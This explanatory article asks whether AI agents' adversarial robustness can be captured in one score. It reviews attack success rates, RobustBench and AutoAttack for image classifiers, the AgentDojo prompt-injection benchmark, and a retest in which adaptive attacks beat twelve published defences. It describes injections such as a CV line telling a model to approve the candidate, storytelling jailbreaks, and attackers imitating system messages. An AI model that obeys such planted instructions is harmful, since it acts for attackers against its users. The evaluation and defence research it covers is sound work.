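# Can the adversarial robustness of AI agents be expressed as a single score without inviting gaming?

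## What a robustness score for an AI agent has to measure

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as email, a browser or a code editor, to carry out tasks. Its adversarial robustness is how well it resists people who try to make it misbehave. Developers, testers and buyers often want a single number for this, most commonly the percentage of attacks that succeed in a test. Researchers have worked on such numbers for about a decade, at first for programs that label images, and much of what they learned also applies to agents.

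Most agent tests cover prompt injection, jailbreaks or both. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, so that it acts for the attacker instead of its user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to judge whether CVs meet a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A pupil might get an AI homework tutor to hand over quiz answers by asking for a story in which a teacher reads them aloud. A jailbreak works against the intent of the model's designer, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues put it in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), while an injection works against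 the intent of the user, whose private files are often the target.

Prompt injection is hard to eliminate because a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Database software can enforce such a boundary, which is how programmers brought SQL injection, an older attack, under control. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection in the same way, and warns against filters that block known wordings, since attackers can rephrase endlessly. If nobody can eliminate the vulnerability, evaluators can only ask how hard an agent is to attack, and it is natural to express the answer as a number.

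### The success rate and what it depends on

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved under stated test conditions. A goal might be to make the agent forward this month's invoices to an outside address. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. If a tester sets 200 goals and the judge counts 14 as achieved, the ASR is 7%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading, because the denominator counts goals rather than attacks. A tester who allows more attempts at each goal can get a higher rate from the same system.

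The test conditions belong in a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute (an attacker who may rewrite the model's internals can defeat any defence). The paper also holds that an attack from outside the stated threat model is useful research but does not break the defence. This is fair to defenders, but it gives whoever writes the threat model considerable power over the result.

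Written out, the success rate has five arguments:

ASR(s, u, G, a, b) = the average, over goals g in G, of p(s, u, g, a, b)

Here s is the system, which includes the model, its settings, and the filters and monitors that safeguard it. The surface u is what the attacker reaches the system through, such as a browser or a coding tool. G is the set of goals, a is the attacker, with their knowledge and methods, and b is the budget, which testers count in attempts, money, expert hours or computation. The probability that this attacker achieves goal g within the budget is p. Changing any of s, u, G, a or b can change the rate, and the last four are not properties of the system.

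Nobody who deploys an agent gets to choose who attacks it, so a definition of robustness has to refer to the strongest attacker. Let A be every attacker the threat model admits. Then the system's vulnerability at budget b is

V(s, u, G, b) = the average, over goals g in G, of the largest p(s, u, g, a, b) for any a in A

and its robustness is 1 − V. The search for the best attack happens separately for each goal, which follows the advice for image classifiers in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). It matters more than it looks. Suppose one attack achieves half the goals and another achieves the other half. A tester who picks the single best attack reports 50%, although an attacker with both would achieve everything.

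Whether the definition should include an attacker's budget is open to dispute. Nasr and colleagues say defences should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computation, and they would not credit a defence that a cluster of commodity processors can overcome in a day. That standard suits their purpose of finding out whether a defence works at all, but it is a poor scale for comparing systems. If well-resourced attackers beat nearly every system, as they beat most of the twelve defences in that paper, then nearly every system gets the same mark and a buyer cannot tell which would hold out longest.

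With the budget kept in, there are two natural ways to get down to one figure, and Carlini and colleagues write both of them for images. In their case the budget is ε, the largest change an attacker may make to a picture. One measure is the worst-case error within that budget:

the average, over pictures x with correct label y, of the largest L(f(x′), y) for any altered picture x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

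where f is the classifier, L is the size of its error and D is the distance between the two pictures. The other measure is the average smallest D that makes the classifier fail. So a tester can fix the spending and report the success, or fix the success and report the spending. The attack success rate is of the former kind; a price per successful attack is of the latter.

### Why a test can only understate vulnerability

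No tester can run every attacker in A, so a test runs an attack suite, a finite set drawn from A. The best attacker in the suite cannot succeed more often than the best attacker in A. Sampling noise and judging errors aside, the measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the true vulnerability for the goals and surface in question, and measured robustness is an upper bound on true robustness. Similarly, the attacks in *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A badly chosen attack, or a good one with too few iterations, makes a model look more robust than it is.

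The true attack success rate can be far higher than the measured one, and the score doesn't show by how much. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found an attack success rate of 0.00%, and that a researcher's targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. An evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

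Mathematical proof can sometimes guarantee a minimum level of robustness against small changes to images. But such a proof generally covers one specific set of pictures, as Carlini and colleagues note, and verifying even a modest network often requires an impractical amount of computation. Agents read free text, where "small" has no obvious meaning and a slight change of wording can shift behaviour unpredictably. Hard limits on tools are a partial exception, since an agent with no means of sending anything out cannot forward the invoices, whatever it reads. But that guarantee rules out only one attacker goal, and an agent with enough such limits to be safe everywhere may not be able to do much useful work.

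Unlike robustness, accuracy can be estimated by drawing a few hundred or a few thousand items from the inputs the model will meet and taking the mean score. More items narrow the error, and rare failures hardly affect the result. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of producing a failure. But an attacker searches for failing inputs deliberately and can reuse any they find.

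The attacks in a robustness test can also depend on the system being tested. The makers of a static benchmark fix the attacks before they see the system, whereas an adaptive attacker designs or adjusts the attack in response to the particular system and its defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* requires the defender to specify the defence completely before the attacker starts work with full knowledge of it. If the defender changes anything afterwards, the attacker gets another turn.

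Static tests are cheap to run and repeatable, and any system that fails one is certainly weak, but a buyer learns very little when a system passes.

### What one number has to leave out

A single robustness score for an agent must fix the attack surface, goals, attacker and budget, or average over them. Either choice can change which agent ranks higher, even if nobody cheats and the agents stay the same. In a hypothetical example, attackers succeed against agent A 2% of the time through its browser and 30% of the time through email, and against agent B 12% of the time through either. With equal weights, A averages 16% and ranks below B. If the browser gets four fifths of the weight because the buyer's staff mostly browse, A averages 7.6% and ranks above B.

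The attacker's budget causes the same problem. One system may stop nearly all casual attempts but fail against a persistent attacker, while another fails occasionally against everyone and not much more often when an attacker persists. A published score is usually the success rate at a single budget, so it can't show this difference. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a curve of attack success rate against budget, extended until the attacks reach 100%.

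A robustness score also doesn't measure how well an agent does its tasks, so an agent that refuses every task is perfectly robust. Carlini and colleagues want every evaluation to report performance without an attacker as well. Buyers therefore need at least one other figure alongside the robustness score to choose an agent.

### Why people want one anyway

The demand for a single score is real and reasonable. In January 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents, and listed hijacking among the dangers (CAISI, 2026). The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the center is building its own evaluation methods and wanted to know how industry measures security now. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026)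 reports wide agreement among respondents that security concerns are a barrier to adopting agents. A buyer with no attack team can still read an attack success rate and write a maximum into a contract. A regulator needs a threshold that an inspector can check, and a developer needs to know whether this quarter's agent is harder to attack than the last one. Vendors already offer such scores. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* ranks models by attack success rate, and the company advertises it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

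Each of these uses puts pressure on the score. The classic statement of what such pressure does comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about Britain's troubled attempt at a new approach to monetary management. The best-known remark in his 1975 paper, easiest to find as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). A first-person account of the episode, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes the line as a humorous throwaway based on limited observation. The observation was that central banks had each targeted the measure of money that best tracked incomes and inflation, and the relationship seemed to break down worst for whichever measure a country had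 picked. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on audit in British universities.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate several mechanisms that go by Goodhart's name, and the one that fits here is adversarial: another party, with goals of its own, causes the collapse. In their simplest setting a regulator cannot see the true goal, so it admits whatever scores above a threshold on a metric. Rewarding the metric adds it to the other party's goals:

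new goal = old goal + the regulator's metric

When a regulator sets a target for a metric, the regulated party looks for a cause of the metric that the regulator assumed was constant, and manipulates it. One example, which may be a legend, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. With robustness scores, the buyer or regulator sets the threshold and the developer does the manipulating. The real attackers are a separate party, and they don't have to use the attacks that were in the test.

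Gaming a robustness score means raising it without a matching gain in the agent's resistance to real attackers. A team can do this by accident if it simply fixes whatever its dashboard flags.

One way to game a robustness score is to train the model on a public attack suite, or on similar attacks, which lowers the attack success rate on that suite. Such overfitting is still somewhat useful in most of machine learning, but Nasr and colleagues argue that this benefit can't be relied on in security, because real attackers look for attacks the suite left out. They report that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

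A developer can make test conditions more favourable without changing the system, by using a quieter attack surface, a weaker attacker, a smaller attack budget, or easier or odder goals. The choice of goals can bias the attack success rate in either direction. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published jailbreak study and found that answering only one would clearly break the provider's policy. A high success rate on such a list shows very little about danger, and a developer could just as easily pick a list that produces a low rate.

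The last route is choosing how to count or report the results. The tester decides how many attempts a goal gets, which runs to publish and who judges them. A judge's errors alone can reorder a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that attackers truly beat half the time. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it misses more real successes on one and raises more false alarms on the other, so the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

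Four questions follow for any scheme that boils robustness down to a score:

1. Does the number measure resistance? That depends on how close the test's attackers came to the strongest one the budget allows, and on whether the judge counted correctly.
2. Can it be compared? Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the usual failure to setting two-year survival under one treatment against three-year survival under another.
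3. Can it be tuned to? Much turns on what developers can learn about the attacks beforehand, and on whether the cheapest way to a better score also stops attackers who have never seen the test.
4. How long does it stay true? Attackers keep what they learn, so for a system that never changes, the best known attack can only get better and the true figure can only get worse. Most agents do change, and then the old score describes a system that nobody is running any more.

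## Image classifiers and the RobustBench leaderboard

Researchers first tried to agree on a single robustness number for image classifiers. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person still sees the same thing, but the classifier mislabels it. The perturbation limit ε is the largest alteration the threat model allows. The best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as deer and trucks, and sets ε at 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by at most 8.

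Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every alteration within ε. Testers usually can't check every alteration, so they report the share that it labels correctly under all the attacks they ran. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 unaltered pictures right. One attack fools it on 30 of those 90, and a second attack also fools it on 30, including 20 of the same pictures. Together the attacks fool it on 40 pictures, so the measured robust accuracy is 50%, although either attack alone would have given 60%.

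### How published defences fell

The standard attack, projected gradient descent, assumes full access to the classifier. It computes the gradient, which shows how to change each colour value to increase the classifier's error fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. A defence can stop this attack by making the classifier more robust, or merely by making the gradient useless for the search. In the second case adversarial examples still exist, and a different search can find them.

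Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named the second effect "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on it. Some of the seven contained a step with no usable gradient. The researchers ran the picture through that step as usual, but computed the gradient as if the step were a smooth function. Against defences that made random changes to the picture or the network, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences passed the picture through a long loop of computation that made the gradient shrink to nothing or explode, so the researchers rewrote the problem in variables that avoided the loop.

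The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Tested on their own, four of the defences fell to 0% accuracy, and the others fell to 5%, 9% and 55%. Adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues had developed, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. It showed no sign of obfuscated gradients and kept 47% accuracy, much better than most of the others.

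Defenders responded by testing their own work harder. Almost no new defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they examined from leading conferences. They had chosen the thirteen to illustrate different ideas and reported on every one, so they did not select only the defences that failed. Many defenders had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

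One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image then make the outputs change abruptly, which makes the gradient useless. Its inventors reported 52.4% robust accuracy for one model, which later attacks cut to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced a second model with the same defence to 0.16%. Another of the thirteen, which changed the quantity that training minimises, fell from a reported 31.4% to zero in a separate test. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

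### AutoAttack

That is an awkward conclusion for anyone who wants a leaderboard, since experts can't spend weeks on every entry. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, set out to see how far automation could go. They blamed many bad evaluations on poorly chosen attack settings and on reliance on one kind of attack. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings for every model:

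1. A gradient search that adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps. At fixed checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the error, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best altered picture so far.
2. The same search with a different measure of error, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
3. A search for the smallest alteration that changes the label.
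4. Square Attack, which tries random changes, keeps those that help, and never uses a gradient. It gets 5,000 tries per picture.

A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it.

The second attack exists because the usual measure of error, cross-entropy, has a weakness. A classifier gives each label a score and picks the highest. If someone multiplies all the scores by 1,000, every decision stays the same, but the classifier looks so confident that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with a ratio. In its basic form it is

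error = −(score of the correct label − highest score among the wrong labels) / (highest score − third-highest score)

This ratio stays the same when the scores are multiplied by a constant, and is positive exactly when the label is wrong. On the defence that fell from 31.4% to zero, the cross-entropy search left 89.48% of pictures correctly labelled, while the search with the new measure left none.

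Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than fifty models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without a random component, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported. For the other, it was 0.03 percentage points higher. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One classifier of handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. All nine results for randomised defences also fell, seven of them by more than 10 points. Several defences whose inventors claimed record robustness were weaker than Madry's adversarial training, which lost only three points.

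So a fixed suite with no knowledge of the particular defence would have corrected most of the published numbers, which is strong evidence against relying on self-reported scores. But Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and it can miss many adversarial examples. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that assembles a tailored attack for each defence from reusable parts. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. Automation can evidently go further than Tramèr and colleagues thought.

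### RobustBench's rules and corrections

RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Earlier competitions, in 2017 and 2018, had deadlines, so they captured only the best defences of the moment. The RobustML site relied entirely on volunteers to attack the listed defences, and they didn't do so often enough. *RobustBench* describes a compromise in which the organisers run AutoAttack on every entry and also accept stronger attack results from anyone.

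An entry needs a public paper, and its developers must share the trained model with the organisers. The organisers exclude three kinds of defence: classifiers whose gradient is generally zero, classifiers with random behaviour, and classifiers that solve an optimisation problem each time they label a picture. These correspond closely to the tricks that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner exposed. The organisers admit that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred measuring fewer defences reliably to including all of them with inflated scores. According to RobustBench's software page, defences of these kinds often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, except for those with concrete provable guarantees.

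AutoAttack also raises a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks found. Square Attack ignores the gradient, so it shouldn't do better than attacks that use it, and when it does, this suggests that the gradient is misleading. k-Winners-Take-All set off the warning, with a robust accuracy of 18.50% under AutoAttack. The organisers lowered that to 7.40%, mainly by running Square Attack 30 times instead of once.

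The leaderboard has separate columns for the AutoAttack result and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found, and ranks models by the second. This matters most for defences that developers add to an already robust model. The table compares four such defences with the models they build on, using RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards.

| Added defence | Original model, best known | With defence, AutoAttack | With defence, best known |
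|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the top CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse on the top CIFAR-100 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on a CIFAR-10 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases the defence appeared to improve the model under AutoAttack but turned out to make it slightly worse. AutoAttack's own gradient search, combined with the stand-in gradient from 2018, broke MeanSparse. Altered pictures made to fool the original model also fooled the neural ODE, which runs the picture through a differential equation. The automatic warning had flagged the neural ODE but none of the MeanSparse entries. Without the extra column, MeanSparse would now rank first on both leaderboards.

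### Why the number worked better here than for agents

Researchers have used robust accuracy to distinguish adversarial training from dozens of defences that did little, and to follow progress over several years on an unchanged test. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the state of research into adversarial attacks, explains why language models are harder to score.

Much of the difference comes from ε, the limit on how much an image can be altered. An alteration within this limit is too small to change what is in the picture, so the correct label stays the same and a program can count the errors. Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit, because a model should never produce the forbidden content, whatever the input. Testers also have to decide whether an answer is harmful. They often leave this to another language model, and a developer can then get a near-perfect score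 with an output filter that resembles the judge, even if the filter misses the same harmful answers as the judge.

Automated attacks also work much better on images than on text. Colour values can change by tiny amounts, so gradient search works well, and automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people. Text changes in whole words or fragments, which makes gradient search inefficient, and in early 2025 human experts still found stronger attacks on language models than automated methods did. A language model's robustness score therefore depends on whom the tester hired to attack it. Language-model defences have also begun to repeat the cycle of impressive results followed by adaptive attacks.

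RobustBench keeps the exact model it tested, whereas companies often update commercial language models without saying so. Most agents would also fail its entry rules, because they usually choose their words partly at random and take text as input, which a gradient search can't adjust in small steps. The conditions that made the score trustworthy for classifiers would therefore exclude most of the systems buyers now want to compare.

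Even under these conditions, the problem is far from solved. In April 2026 the best CIFAR-10 model had 73.71% robust accuracy, up from 44.04% for Madry's 2018 model. It still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. The newest of the 98 robust models on the list date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the same model first. The test isn't saturated, but researchers have largely moved on to language models, as Rando and colleagues note.

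### What accuracy at one ε leaves out

Developers may have tuned their models to AutoAttack. Only four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have a best known score more than one point below their AutoAttack score. That could mean that AutoAttack is accurate for the rest, or that few people have attacked them individually.

Some independent evidence favours the first reading. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks that don't need access to the target's internals on leading robust models for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Models that did well against AutoAttack also resisted these attacks better. One of the strongest attacks succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary model and 2.17% of the time against an adversarially trained one from 2020. But attacks without inside access are generally weaker, so these results can't rule out a weakness that only someone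 with access would find.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer check by testing its own attack suites on 13 models that were not used to design them. At the leaderboard's usual ε, the largest suite gave robust accuracies that averaged only 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack's. That suite includes a modified version of AutoAttack's gradient search, so the two results are not fully independent, but their agreement makes large hidden errors in these models' scores less likely.

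The choice of perturbation is a more serious limitation. The usual limit applies to each colour value separately, but an attacker might instead make large changes to a few pixels or face a limit on the sum of all changes. In the tests by Scionis and colleagues, the model that ranked first under the usual limit had about 67% robust accuracy under that limit and about 8% under a limit on the sum. A model trained against changes to a few pixels ranked first in that category but had 0% robust accuracy under the usual limit. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) likewise lists failure to transfer between threat models among the main drawbacks of adversarial training. None of these limits covers an attacker who rotates the picture or sticks a patch on it.

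The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy on unaltered images but does not use it in the ranking. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that recent robust models have narrowed the gap in this accuracy with conventionally trained models, but that the gap remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

### Curves in place of a single ε

Scionis and colleagues also object to measuring at one ε. They propose a robustness–perturbation curve, which shows robust accuracy at every limit:

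ρ(ε) = the share of pictures for which the smallest successful alteration is larger than ε

Which of two models has the higher robust accuracy can depend on ε, the limit on how much an attacker may alter each picture. In a test with three pictures, for example, the smallest alterations that cause an error might be 2, 6 and 10 steps for model A, and 5, 5 and 5 for model B. At a limit of 4 steps, A has 67% robust accuracy and B has 100%. At 8 steps, A has 33% and B has 0%.

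Such crossings occur among real models. When Scionis and colleagues varied the limit on the overall size of the alteration, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. The headline leaderboard looks steadier, because under the usual limit on each colour value they found only one pair of models, on ImageNet, that swapped places beyond the standard ε.

To estimate the curves, they run a pool of attacks that each search for the smallest successful alteration, and keep the smallest one found for each picture. Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they also build suites limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. An algorithm builds each suite by repeatedly adding whichever attack, or extra effort on an attack, brings the most improvement per query. More queries can never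 raise a model's curve, so a tester can reject a new model after the 4,000-query run if its curve already lies below the fully tested curve of an older one. The same approach could work for agents, with the attacker's computation on the horizontal axis instead of ε.

To rank models, Scionis and colleagues reduce the curve to a single number again. For each picture, they take the model that requires the largest alteration to fool, which gives 5, 6 and 10 steps in the example. They call the resulting curve the defence frontier. A model's Defense Optimality Index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. The area under a curve equals the average size of the smallest successful alteration, so A scores 6/7, or 86%, and B scores 5/7, or 71%. The index is essentially the second of Carlini and colleagues' two measures from 2019, rescaled against the best available models.

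The index avoids an arbitrary ε by giving equal weight to every ε up to the end of the frontier, but that weighting is also a choice. A buyer who only cares about alterations of up to 4 steps should prefer B, which the index ranks lower. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show where a model is strong, and advise practitioners to look at the part of the curve that matters to them. The index also depends on which models are in the comparison, so they have fixed and published a reference set. All the attacks in their pool follow gradients, so a defence that obfuscates its gradients could still get a curve that overstates its robustness.

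## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who adapted

Researchers who propose a defence against prompt injection often test it on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent carries out tasks while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built it with four task areas: a workspace (email, calendar and cloud storage), the chat service Slack, travel booking and online banking.

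### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Each area in AgentDojo has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, such as transferring money to the attacker's account. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same area. The workspace area has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 pairs. The four areas together have 97 user tasks and 629 pairs.

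For each pair, the test puts an injection into something the agent must read for the user task, such as an email or a web page. The agent then chooses its own tools and works until it has finished. A program then inspects the simulated inbox, calendar or bank account to see whether the attack succeeded, for example whether money has gone to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge, because an injection good enough to fool the agent might fool the judge too.

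AgentDojo reports three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user task and the attack has no side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker gets what they wanted.

The attack success rate is easy to misread without the other two measures. Suppose an office assistant handles 100 requests, each of which requires it to read an email containing an injection. With no defence, it completes 55 requests and attackers succeed 40 times. Filter A deletes every email that asks for anything. Attackers then succeed only twice, but the assistant completes only 15 requests, since most office email asks for something. With filter B, attackers succeed 8 times and the assistant completes 65 requests. Judged by attack success rate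 alone, filter A is better, at 2% compared with 8% for filter B.

Debenedetti and colleagues added defences to an agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o. A detector that aborts the task when it suspects an injection cut the attack success rate to 8%. A tool filter, which makes the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, cut it to 7.5%. These rates are nearly equal, but utility under attack fell from 50% to 21% with the detector and rose to 56% with the tool filter.

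Utility under attack can hide a security problem when used as a single score, even though it penalises both hijacked agents and useless ones. Repeating the user's request after each tool call gave the highest utility under attack of the defences tested, 67%, but attackers still succeeded in 28% of pairs. A buyer who ranked defences by utility under attack would prefer this one to the tool filter, which let through about a quarter as many attacks.

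An agent can also get a low attack success rate by being incompetent, because weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's instructions even when they attempt to. Of the ten models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, Command R+ had the lowest rate, about 1%, but it completed only 25% of its tasks when nobody attacked.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, because they did not want it to be a static benchmark. But it comes with a few handwritten injections, and Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoDojo* that most developers of defences have tested against fixed injections like these.

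### The retest

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released their retest of twelve recent defences in October 2025. They presented it at the security conference USENIX Security in 2026. Seven of the defences are meant to stop injections in AgentDojo's tasks, an eighth is a model trained for the same purpose, and the other four came with their own tests.

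The researchers chose the twelve defences to cover a wide range of techniques rather than at random. They left out designs in which the agent settles its plan before reading outside text, such as the tool filter above. An injection can't change a plan the agent has already settled, so the attacks would have failed against these designs in most of the selected scenarios. The results therefore apply to defences that rely on a model to resist an injection or on a filter to spot it.

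All the attacks follow the same loop: propose an input, score how close it came to working, then keep and revise the most promising attempts. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of this loop.

- **Gradient search** calculates which changes to the text would make the wanted output more likely. They used it against only one defence.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains a language model to write better attacks. It got five tries per session and 32 sessions for each test item, and could read the methods section of the paper that described the defence.
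- **Evolutionary search** has a language model rewrite the best earlier attempts, with feedback on how the agent responded, for up to 800 queries.
- **People** attacked the agents in an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's tool calls, and shorter successful injections earned more points.

The table gives the attack success rates from the paper's main chart, which Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, wrote out in numbers.

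| Defence | How it is meant to work | Static or weak attack | Adaptive automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised passage to the prompt | 0% | 99% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 62% | 100% |
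| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections, including in agents | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters text with a trained classifier | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a trained classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a trained classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters text with Google's proprietary detector | 0% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks that a model reading the text can still repeat a secret key | 0% | 80% |
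| MELON | Reruns the agent with a dummy request and looks for the same tool calls | 0% | 89% |

The adaptive attacks reached success rates of at least 90% against nine of the twelve defences. Some of these figures differ from others in the same paper. For RPO, the text gives 98% with reinforcement learning and 96% with gradient search. The developers of MetaSecAlign had reported 2%, not 5%, on AgentDojo's static attacks. For MELON, the text gives 76% when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when they knew how it worked, both on Llama 3.3 70B. The chart's 89% matches the detailed results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

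The only discrepancy that matters is in Model Armor's static rate. The chart shows 0%, but the detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show 28%, compared with 30% for the same model with no defence. Spotlighting and PromptGuard also stayed within 4 points of that 30%, so on this model all three defences barely helped even against the static attacks.

The detailed results also include GPT-5 Mini, on which the static attack never succeeded, even without a defence, so its failure when a defence was added isn't evidence that the defence works. The evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise these rates too, but they didn't test that.

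Some defences did slow the attacker down. Among the scenarios that the search eventually broke on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. Whether such a small delay counts as security depends on attackers' resources. PIGuard also cut the share of user tasks completed when there was no attack from 74% to 39%.

### What the people found

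At least one participant beat each challenge in the competition, including the 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search also attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of those 29, but the comparison is between many people and a single run of a program. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

The same competition's results look very different when counted by submission. Attackers broke MELON, but only 0.4% of submissions succeeded when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, compared with 11.1% when there was no defence. On another challenge, the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% without PromptGuard to 23.8% with it. This increase is more likely to reflect a different mix of participants and attempts than help from the filter, since some participants were experts and others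 may have sent the same text repeatedly.

### Why the table does not rank the defences

Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers are not necessarily comparable across defences and were not meant to rank them. They mostly followed each defence's original test, so the attacker's goal varies a great deal, from getting harmful answers (RPO and Circuit Breakers) to making the model print a chosen word (StruQ). The AgentDojo figures come from a subset of 80 pairs that leaves out banking, which they considered less realistic for today's agents.

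In the test of Data Sentinel, the attacker tried to make a model do a different task from the one it had been given, such as sorting spam instead of judging whether a text was positive or negative. The 80% is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, not a success rate in the usual sense. An undefended model is about as accurate, so the defence failed about as completely as StruQ, although the table makes it look 20 points better.

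In each row of the table, the static result gave little idea of what an adaptive attacker could do. The same was true of the thirteen image-classifier defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020.

### Why practising on known attacks doesn't generalise

The developers of the three training-based defences generated adversarial examples with a mixture of simple rules and automated search, then trained their models to resist them. A model trained this way may learn to recognise the format or tone the examples share, rather than notice when someone other than the user is giving orders. The reinforcement-learning attacker mostly got past such defences by imitating messages from the system itself.

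The adversarial training that held up for image classifiers avoids this by generating new attacks against the current model throughout training, so the model can't just memorise old ones.

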